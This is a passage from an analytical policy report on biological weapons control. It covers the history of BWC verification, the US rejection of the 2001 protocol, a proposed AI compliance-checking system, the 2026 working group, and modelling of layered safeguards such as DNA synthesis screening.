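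Defenders of inspection reply that its purpose is to make cheating harder and to build up a pattern of evidence, not to produce a verdict from one visit. Revill lists signs that might form part of such a pattern: military laboratories that publish nothing, secret purchases of dual-use equipment, and repeated refusals to answer other governments' questions. None proves a breach, but a state that wants to avoid all of them has to keep many people, invoices and buildings consistent with a false story for years.

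The chance that random inspections will expose a weapons programme depends on the programme's size. Suppose inspectors visit 100 of the 5,000 facilities at random each year and recognise illicit work 90 per cent of the time. A single hidden site then has a 1.8 per cent chance of discovery in a year (0.02 × 0.9), and about 17 per cent over ten years. If one government runs all five illicit sites, inspectors have about a 60 per cent chance of exposing at least one in ten years. These figures assume that the sites are on the inspectors' list, which a careful cheat would try to prevent. Inspectors who chose their visits using import records or a defector's account would find more illicit sites than inspectors who chose at random.

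The defenders' argument seems right for large state programmes but weak for a small team in a rented building. It also depends on how states respond when they detect a violation. Revill argues that they must be willing to enforce a treaty even when that does not suit their immediate interests, which the United States and Britain were not willing to do in the Soviet case.

### Visits between the United States, Britain and Russia

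In September 1992, after President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open sites to one another. Western teams visited civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams toured sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The visits tapered off in the mid-1990s because the governments could not agree on terms for military sites, and Western inspectors never entered the Russian military laboratories that worried them most.

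The visitors did learn things. On an earlier visit, in January 1991, a laboratory worker at a Siberian institute reportedly told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff worked with smallpox, which the managers denied. But what a team reports also depends on what its government wants to hear. Ken Alibek of Biopreparat, who visited American sites with a Soviet team in December 1991, later wrote that he saw no evidence of a weapons programme but that his superiors wanted a report saying there was one. One of the Pfizer plants stood on the site of a wartime germ-weapons factory, and Russian visitors reportedly treated what remained of the factory as suspicious.

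Letting rivals inspect each other directly is therefore a poor model. An international inspectorate with fixed procedures would be harder to accuse of bias, though the host government could still refuse to believe its findings.

### The protocol that failed

Companies worry that an inspector will learn how they make a drug, and armies worry that an inspector will learn which germs their vaccines do not stop. During the VEREX study, Canada and the Netherlands jointly ran a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain ran one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three said that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. The trials are decent evidence that procedures can protect a company, but they involved only friendly participants, so they show little about whether those procedures would work against an inspector who had come to spy.

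Tristan Volpe, a political scientist who contributed to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, gives a more general reason why verification is difficult. Biotechnology is deeply embedded in both civilian and military life, and the two uses are hard to tell apart, so he places it in a "dead zone" for verifiable cooperation. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell a weapon from a medicine, and closer inspection would also reveal more about other activities.

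In 1994 the BWC's members met to consider the experts' findings. A paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994) records a general view that the findings were a good basis for further work. The members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, under which states would have declared their most relevant facilities, received routine visits and accepted investigations of suspected breaches. Revill reports plans for an organisation of about 250 people making about 100 visits and inspections a year, at an annual cost of $30 million.

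Negotiations began in 1995 and moved slowly. Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not agreed on, and a draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) had them around "verification". In March 2001 Tóth, who chaired these talks too, offered a compromise text.

The United States rejected the BWC protocol on 25 July 2001. Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, told the other delegations that it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States also refused to continue negotiating, and Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called this a "double rejection". The talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

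Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a "huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Inspections could reveal too little about cheats and too much about everyone else, even though the two claims seem to be in tension. A visitor to a vaccine plant might learn a valuable production method without finding out whether the country has a weapons laboratory elsewhere. But Mahley's argument leaves out the comparison with having no inspections. Another witness, the former US ambassador James Leonard, made that comparison. According to the American summary published with Mahley's testimony to Congress two weeks earlier, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), Leonard conceded that the text had clear imperfections but thought that completing it would make the United States safer.

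The decision looked worse in September, when the *New York Times* disclosed the three secret American biodefence projects. Critics suspected that the government had wanted to keep such work away from inspectors. Some observers of the talks believe that they would have failed even without the American announcement, because several governments were holding out for changes that would have weakened the Convention. They may be right, but the announcement meant that this was never tested.

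### How chemical inspections compare

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the obvious model, since it also bans a whole class of weapon. Its members declare their relevant chemical plants and any old weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations on site. The convention has 193 members, according to TASS (2026), slightly more than the BWC. Most of the other figures in the table come from Revill.

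| | BWC today | Protocol planned before 2001 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 | About 250 | About 500 |
| Annual budget | About $2.1 million | $30 million, or $53 million after inflation | $81.2 million in 2023 |
| Site visits a year | None | About 100 | 162 at chemical facilities in 2023 |
| Suspected breach | Complaint to the Security Council | Investigation by the new organisation | Challenge inspection, which no state has ever requested |

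Chemical inspectors have an easier job because a militarily useful stock of nerve agent weighs tonnes, does not reproduce, and is made from ingredients that a factory has to buy and account for. The OPCW watched its members destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons, a task they completed in 2023. Revill says that the accounting methods of nuclear and chemical inspection do not apply to biology.

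Even with these advantages, the chemical system has missed a good deal. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons it declared, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for a chemical attack. Members can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in a member state, but none has done so since the treaty came into force in 1997, presumably because a government that demands one and finds nothing will look foolish and may face a similar demand in return.

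A biological inspectorate would probably have the same trouble. Still, the routine part of the chemical system has worked better than its critics expected, and the BWC lacks a routine more than anything else. Visits would give officials in each country a reason to keep proper records, and would show everyone else what normal activity looks like, so that something strange might stand out.

### An AI system for checking compliance

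On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data it would use, who would run it or what would follow if it flagged a country.

Some verification work would suit AI. Two of the VEREX measures, reading scientific publications and tracking transfers of equipment, were limited by how much a few analysts could review. A language model can read papers, patents, tenders and customs records in dozens of languages and compare them with a government's annual declaration. It might find a mismatch like Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth medium much faster than UNSCOM did.

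Rare events cause the same trouble for software as for people. In the invented example, a system would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent before even half of its flags were right. Developers would struggle to show that they had done this, because they have only about two dozen past programmes to learn from, most of them decades old and poorly documented. A government that knew which records the system used could also remove evidence from them, and the system would miss any work that leaves no public trace.

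Trust may be the hardest part. Russia would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American AI model, or the United States one based on a Chinese model, unless people could trace the evidence to documents they could check themselves. AI is more promising for choosing which questions to ask or which sites to visit than for deciding whether a state has broken the ban. But someone must have the right to ask those questions and visit those sites, which requires an agreement between states.

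Any government could run such a system on public data without a treaty, but other governments would then give its findings about as much weight as they now give that government's intelligence reports. A year after the speech, there was little sign of the plan in the Geneva negotiations. CBW Events, which followed the August 2026 session day by day, recorded the American delegation questioning the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, but recorded no discussion of an AI system.

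### The working group's last week

The BWC's members did not formally discuss verification for about two decades after 2001. In December 2022, their review conference created a working group on strengthening the Convention, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. CBW Events reported in *The WG6 halfway point and setting the scene for compliance and verification* (2025) that the group was ahead of schedule halfway through its two-week session in August 2025. The chair, Frederico Meyer, prepared a *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for the December session, but the group agreed on only about half of the text by the end of that session (CBW Events, 2025). It made modest progress at another session in February 2026.

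Delegates mark text green once they have agreed on it formally and yellow if they have agreed only in private consultations. On the first day of the August 2026 session, several refused to confirm in public what they had accepted in private, and Meyer said he was "really disappointed". By the end of that week, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. But even the green paragraphs lapse unless members adopt the whole document, and the remaining text covers old disputes over sanctions, export controls and the role of consensus.

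Almost all of the part on verification is now marked green. It would set up another working group, open to every member, to discuss verification, rather than create an inspectorate. In a United Nations transcript, a facilitator proposes that the group discuss activities banned by Article I; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. VEREX was asked to study a similar list in 1991. Delegates still disagree on whether the group may consider legally binding arrangements. India wants any arrangement to apply equally to every member.

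Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами* reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called in September for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. Russia risks little by calling for one while the United States opposes binding terms, because it can easily avoid showing how much verification it would accept. Its record on opening its own military laboratories is a reason to doubt how far it would go.

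The working group meets for the last time on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Besides the discussions on verification, its report would recommend one permanent mechanism for scientific advice and another for cooperation and assistance. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) doubts whether the group has made enough progress to finish on time, and adds that new bodies will matter only if states give them money, experts and political support. The members' annual meeting, which Russia blocked in 2025, follows on 14–16 December and has to set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

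Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was still optimistic, but that the process could collapse if they failed to agree. Governments would then have little reason to fund another four years of talks. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports for CBW Events, has heard individual delegates wonder about strengthening the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. That treaty contains no promise of peaceful cooperation for states to argue over, and the UN Secretary-General can already send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack without asking the Security Council. But because the Protocol covers only use, those experts could start work only after an apparent attack.

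## Whether combining the layers manages the risk

Grant conditions do not bind a company that pays for its own research. A DNA supplier cannot question a customer who buys elsewhere, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Many specialists argue that no safeguard has to work alone, because several imperfect ones can together stop most of what any one of them would miss.

### From a web of deterrence to defence in depth

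According to the introduction to *A Web of Prevention* (Feakes, Rappert and McLeish, 2007), this idea entered the debate on biological weapons in 1993. Graham Pearson, who then ran Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, wrote that no arms control agreement was certain to work. He wanted governments to add export controls, protection against attack, and a determined response to any state that acquired or used such weapons. He called the combination a "web of deterrence". A state tempted to cheat would find materials harder to buy, would gain less from attacking a protected enemy, and could expect to be punished.

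In 2002 the International Committee of the Red Cross launched a broader version, which it called a "web of prevention", that involved scientists as well as states. It compared the approach to fire prevention, where a city with smoke alarms still needs fire doors and a fire brigade.

In the 1990s, governments put nearly all their effort into a verification protocol for the BWC and neglected other measures. The protocol collapsed in 2001. Feakes and colleagues conclude that no single treaty can solve the problem and that states cannot manage it by themselves.

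Recent papers argue for a similar approach, which they call "defence in depth". Chan and colleagues divide the work among eight kinds of organisation, from AI developers to public health agencies. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes audited safeguards in AI models, screening of all but the shortest DNA orders, licences for sensitive laboratory equipment and faster detection of outbreaks. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy by staff of the funder Sentinel Bio, focuses on synthesis screening but recommends backing it up with other safeguards.

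For layering to work, each safeguard must stop some attempts. The safeguards must also fail for different reasons, so that one catches what another misses, and together they must reach everyone who could cause harm. Each safeguard probably stops some attempts, although documented cases are rare. It is much less clear that the safeguards fail for different reasons or that together they reach everyone.

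### When safeguards fail together

Suppose that three safeguards stop 60, 50 and 40 per cent of attempts. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12.

Only 12 per cent of attempts succeed, compared with 40 per cent under the best safeguard alone. But if the same attempts defeat all three safeguards, 40 per cent still succeed, and the two weaker safeguards add nothing. If the safeguards cover one another's gaps perfectly, no attempts succeed. The safeguards' individual failure rates alone are therefore consistent with anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of attempts succeeding.

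The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only when the holes in the slices line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies his model to methods for making AI safe and examines whether those methods have the same holes. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single event or mistake that disables several protections.

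*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how a mistaken assumption can weaken protection at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 an electrical fault there released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a far greater flow than in the worst credible accident in an earlier risk analysis. Protections designed for the smaller release could all have failed together, however many there were.

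In biology, the most likely reason for several safeguards to fail together is that the person has good credentials. Suppose insiders make 20 of every 100 attempts and pass all three safeguards, while the safeguards, taken separately, stop 75, 62.5 and 50 per cent of the 80 attempts by outsiders. The safeguards still stop 60, 50 and 40 per cent of all attempts. But 20 insiders and about 4 outsiders now succeed, about twice the 12 expected from multiplying the overall failure rates. A fourth safeguard would prevent about 2 more successes if it stopped half of the remaining outsiders, and 5 if it stopped a quarter of the insiders.

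An AI company's verification programme, a DNA supplier's customer check and an FBI records check overlap because all three look for signs that somebody is a legitimate scientist. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed them all.

The Alberta team's recreation of horsepox may be another case in which separate checks were not independent. The team worked under Canada's licensing law, found a company willing to make the DNA and found a journal willing to publish the paper. Officials, suppliers and editors may all have been reassured by the same facts: the scientists were reputable and wanted a better vaccine. Whether anyone should have stopped them is still in dispute.

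Common standards can also make safeguards fail together. Under NSTM-6, the US screening policy, NIST will maintain one list of sequences of concern and one algorithm for identifying them. This should improve screening at the worst suppliers, but every supplier could then miss the same sequence. Chan and colleagues attribute several weaknesses of current screening software to its reliance on resemblance to known hazards. NIST could reduce the danger by approving tools that work in different ways.

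Safeguards can also do better than independent ones when the people who run them share information. The Cologne ricin plot was discovered because an intelligence service noticed some purchases and told the German police. A refused DNA order, a blocked conversation with an AI model and an odd equipment purchase may each have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify a visit. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio now want to combine such signals and pass them to law enforcement. This would mean sharing data about many innocent scientists, so it would need strict limits on who sees the data and for how long.

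### What incomplete coverage does

If screening covers 80 per cent of DNA orders and detects 90 per cent of the dangerous orders it covers, it stops 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of malicious buyers who choose a supplier at random, but none of those who deliberately choose a supplier that does not screen.

IFP therefore wants attackers to be unable to tell which companies might let an order through, an aim it calls "strategic ambiguity". It also wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent of them to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, while DNA remains cheap and easy for honest customers to buy.

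Its model is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police to track stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had a transmitter, and theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison slightly overstates how well screening deters attackers. Customers can tell when a supplier is checking them, because it has to ask them questions. Car thieves also steal repeatedly, so a small risk of arrest each time adds up, whereas someone planning an attack may need only one successful purchase.

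The goal of keeping attackers unsure which suppliers screen also conflicts with NSTM-6. Laboratories with federal grants must buy from certified suppliers, so they need to know which ones are certified. IFP warns that a public list of companies that screen would show attackers which ones to avoid. Attackers would still have some doubt, because an uncertified company might screen voluntarily, but a law covering every supplier would resolve the conflict better.

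Sentinel Bio worked with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande to model a buyer who, on each attempt, may find a supplier that does not screen or get past one that does. A buyer who is refused may give up, face arrest or try again. In this model, screening achieves almost nothing when coverage is patchy, but its benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent.

A simpler calculation gives a curve of the same general shape. Let *c* be the share of orders that suppliers screen, and suppose they detect 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. Half of the buyers they refuse give up or go to prison, and the rest try again at random. The chance that a buyer eventually succeeds is then

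(1 − 0.9*c*) ÷ (1 − 0.45*c*).

| Share of orders screened | Buyers who eventually succeed |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 32 per cent |

Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent stops another 5 buyers in every 100, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent stops another 12. The gain is smaller at low coverage because a refused buyer who tries again will probably reach a supplier that does not screen. The calculation also shows why suppliers should report suspicious orders. Unless screening were perfect, every refused buyer would eventually succeed if they kept trying and the police never found them.

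The curve's shape is more reliable than its figures. Sentinel Bio shares its full model only on request, and estimates of how attackers respond to a refusal must rest largely on judgement because there are so few real cases. Sentinel Bio also funds work on screening, so its staff have an interest in the conclusion. But the basic point, that the last unscreened suppliers matter more than the first, does not depend on these figures.

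### Which safeguards reach whom

Screening is only one layer, and a buyer who avoids it may still meet another. How many others depends on who the person is.

| Layer | Honest researcher who misjudges a project | Insider who means harm | Outside group or individual | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and codes | Useful, with training | Colleagues may speak up | Almost none | Almost none |
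| Funding conditions | Strong, if there is public money | Weak, since reviewers see only the stated project | None | None, since the state pays |
| Synthesis screening | May prompt a useful question | Weak against good credentials | Strong, if the supplier checks | Weak, since a state can make its own DNA |
| Licences and vetting | Improve security, but seldom test the idea | The main barrier | Block lawful access to listed agents | None, since the state issues the licences |
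| Criminal law | Little effect on honest mistakes | Deters some | Deters some and lets police act early | Almost none at home |
| Export controls | Apply to some transfers abroad | Little, unless material crosses a border | Some, on purchases abroad | Some, on purchases abroad |
| AI safeguards | Little | Weak against verified scientists | Some, on models the developer controls | Weak, since a state can run its own models |
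| BWC and Resolution 1540 | Through national law | Through national law | Through national law | The BWC is the main legal limit, without inspectors |

No one faces all eight layers in the table as serious obstacles. An honest researcher mostly encounters guidelines and grant reviews, which work well because that person wants to comply. In a private company there is no grant review, and much depends on the company's own culture. The measures that work against an insider all operate within one institution, so a badly run laboratory may fail at all of them at once.

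Outsiders face the most layers of control. They may need advice from an AI model, DNA from a supplier and a place to work, and the police can arrest them at any stage. But Aum Shinrikyo's biggest obstacle was its lack of practical skill, rather than any government control. If AI makes that skill easier to acquire, one of the most effective barriers to outsiders will weaken, and the legal barriers will matter more.

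Very little besides the treaty constrains a state weapons programme, and the government can turn the other layers to its own use. Harris reports that the Soviet programme used facilities belonging to the ministries of health, agriculture and chemical industry, among other bodies. Ministries like these would normally license and inspect laboratories. Export controls can still slow a state that has to buy abroad. Harris notes that Iraq's programme used materials and equipment from Western companies, which stricter exporters could have refused to sell.

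Layering is therefore most convincing as a defense against outsiders and least convincing against states, which have had by far the greatest ability to make these weapons. Adding a ninth safeguard for DNA buyers or grant recipients would do nothing to stop a state. The closest equivalent for states is to combine declarations, inspections, trade records and intelligence, but governments have not agreed to the inspections.

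### What layering costs

Honest researchers cannot avoid the layers as easily as an attacker might. Suppose that a project must pass three checks and that each wrongly delays 5 per cent of harmless work. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless projects delayed at least once is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

So about one harmless project in seven is delayed. Checks that fail for different reasons stop more attackers than checks that overlap, but they also delay more honest people.

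A shared credential would reduce repeated checks. A researcher who orders from three DNA companies may now have to prove three times that the work is legitimate, according to IFP, which favours a single credential that AI companies could also accept. It cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. But the companies' checks would no longer be independent, since anyone who obtained a shared credential dishonestly could use it everywhere. Governments could accept one credential for ordinary work and still require a separate check for the most dangerous material.

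IFP also cites an estimate that mandatory screening would bring British society £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost. Such estimates depend heavily on how many pandemics screening would prevent, which nobody can observe. Even a large error might not change whether a cheap automated check is worthwhile, but it could easily change the conclusion about a rule that closes laboratories.

Restrictions may also do harm that no cost estimate for a single rule would include. In 2006 Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called for scientists to forgo dangerous experiments. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, replied that natural diseases kill millions and that controls on biology were "particularly foolish". He argued that if Western universities turned away Sudanese pathology students, Sudan would lack the specialists to stop the next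 epidemic. The microbiologist Ronald Atlas supported reasonable security rules, but in *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he warned against a regulatory system that would cut American biologists off from foreign colleagues.

Anderson is right that excluding whole nationalities would be harmful, and such a ban would also miss most insiders. His argument is weaker against DNA screening, which checks what a customer is ordering and can treat a hospital in Khartoum the same as one in Boston.

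**False reassurance.** Adding safeguards can make the people running each one less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites might reduce security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three reasons: guards may share a weakness, each may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. A computer simulation supported two of the three.

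The same could happen in biology. A journal editor may assume that the funder has already checked for misuse, while the funder relies on the university to check. An AI company may relax its filters because DNA suppliers screen orders.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects exist but showed that the conclusion depends heavily on their size. In one of Sagan's examples, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, and a force of six is useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each extra guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value. The force then became much more effective than Sagan's ever was, and its effectiveness never collapsed.

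Bunn recommended collecting more data from mock attacks on nuclear sites. NIST's planned tests of DNA suppliers are a start, but they would cover only one layer. A fuller exercise would follow a suspicious order from the supplier to the FBI and then to the customer's university, to see whether anyone acts on it.

Each of the eight kinds of organisation in Chan's scheme has a task, and Chan and colleagues find a gap in every one, but none of the eight is responsible for how the layers work together. Feakes and colleagues noticed this problem in the 1990s, when few people or agencies in any government had an overview of all the measures against biological weapons. In Reedley, several agencies had authority over parts of an illegal laboratory's business, but it was a city code officer who found the laboratory.

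Staffing is also thin. Sentinel Bio's staff counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, although their 2030 targets include those machines. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* strategy calls for new coordination offices and a national biosecurity institute. A new office would help only if it could make other agencies act, since one that only held meetings would add another body for everyone to rely on.

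Most proposals for layering say too little about initiatives outside the West, as Feakes and colleagues acknowledge of their own book. The Australia Group's members set export rules for countries that had no vote on them. A poor country with a few laboratories may have to copy safeguards designed for the United States while its hospitals lack basic diagnostic tests.

For DNA, at least, the most important missing partner is China rather than a poor country. IFP estimates that 33 per cent of companies selling gene-length DNA are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. Screening laws in those three places would cover about 69 per cent of suppliers, without requiring anything of countries that have no suppliers. A few other producing countries would have to join to reach IFP's target of 80 per cent.

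### One chokepoint or better defences

If money and attention are limited, strengthening one layer may be better than adding another. In the example with three independent safeguards, 12 per cent of attempts succeeded. Adding a fourth that stopped 40 per cent of attempts would reduce this to 7.2 per cent. Improving the best existing safeguard so that it stopped 90 per cent of attempts instead of 60 would reduce it to 3 per cent. If the safeguards all failed on the same attempts, the fourth would stop no further attempts, but improving the best one would still cut the share that succeeded from 40 to 10 per cent.

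Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places to put a safeguard, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every attempt to engineer a dangerous pathogen needs synthetic DNA, an order reveals something about the buyer's purpose, and only about 200 companies sell DNA of gene length. Safeguards on biological design tools are far less developed. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, only 3 per cent of those tools had any safeguards in 2025.

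But in November 2026, five months after the strategy appeared, Monrad and colleagues wrote that technical advances had made screening gene-length DNA insufficient by itself. There is still a good case for starting with DNA, but they are now extending their work to shorter DNA, contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens. They also say they would give screening a lower priority if it became less reliable.

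The other rival view is that governments should spend less on preventing attacks and more on surviving them. Early detection, vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. They work whether the attacker is an insider, a cult or a government, so they cover the state programmes that most of the other layers miss.

Defences are also partly independent of preventive checks, which can all fail for the same reason. A scientist with perfect credentials can pass both a customer check and a records search, but credentials don't affect whether a sewage sensor detects a pathogen. If prevention halves the chance of an epidemic and a better response halves the deaths from one, expected deaths fall to a quarter.

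Defences also share weaknesses. According to Harris, Soviet scientists worked on agents that would resist antibiotics and vaccines. A state might therefore choose a weapon that defeats its enemy's stored medicines. Cleaner air and good masks are safer investments in this respect because they do not depend on knowing which germ is coming. The Belfer Center says health systems often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread. Chan and colleagues expect wastewater monitoring to shorten this delay, but warn that surveillance is uneven and its samples may be biased.

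Some defensive work adds to the risk, though ventilation and masks do not. After the anthrax letters, the US National Institutes of Health increased its biodefence research budget from $25 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2002, according to Issues in Science and Technology. More research on vaccines against dangerous pathogens means that more laboratories hold those pathogens and more people have access to them. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist who the FBI concluded had sent the letters, worked on anthrax vaccines.

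Defences are also slow to build. IFP points out that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. It presents DNA screening as a way to gain time until better defences are ready. Putting screening first seems right for the next few years, because most of the system already exists and extending it is cheap. Over a longer period, more of the money should go to defences that work against any germ, because a government with its own laboratories can avoid screening by making DNA itself.
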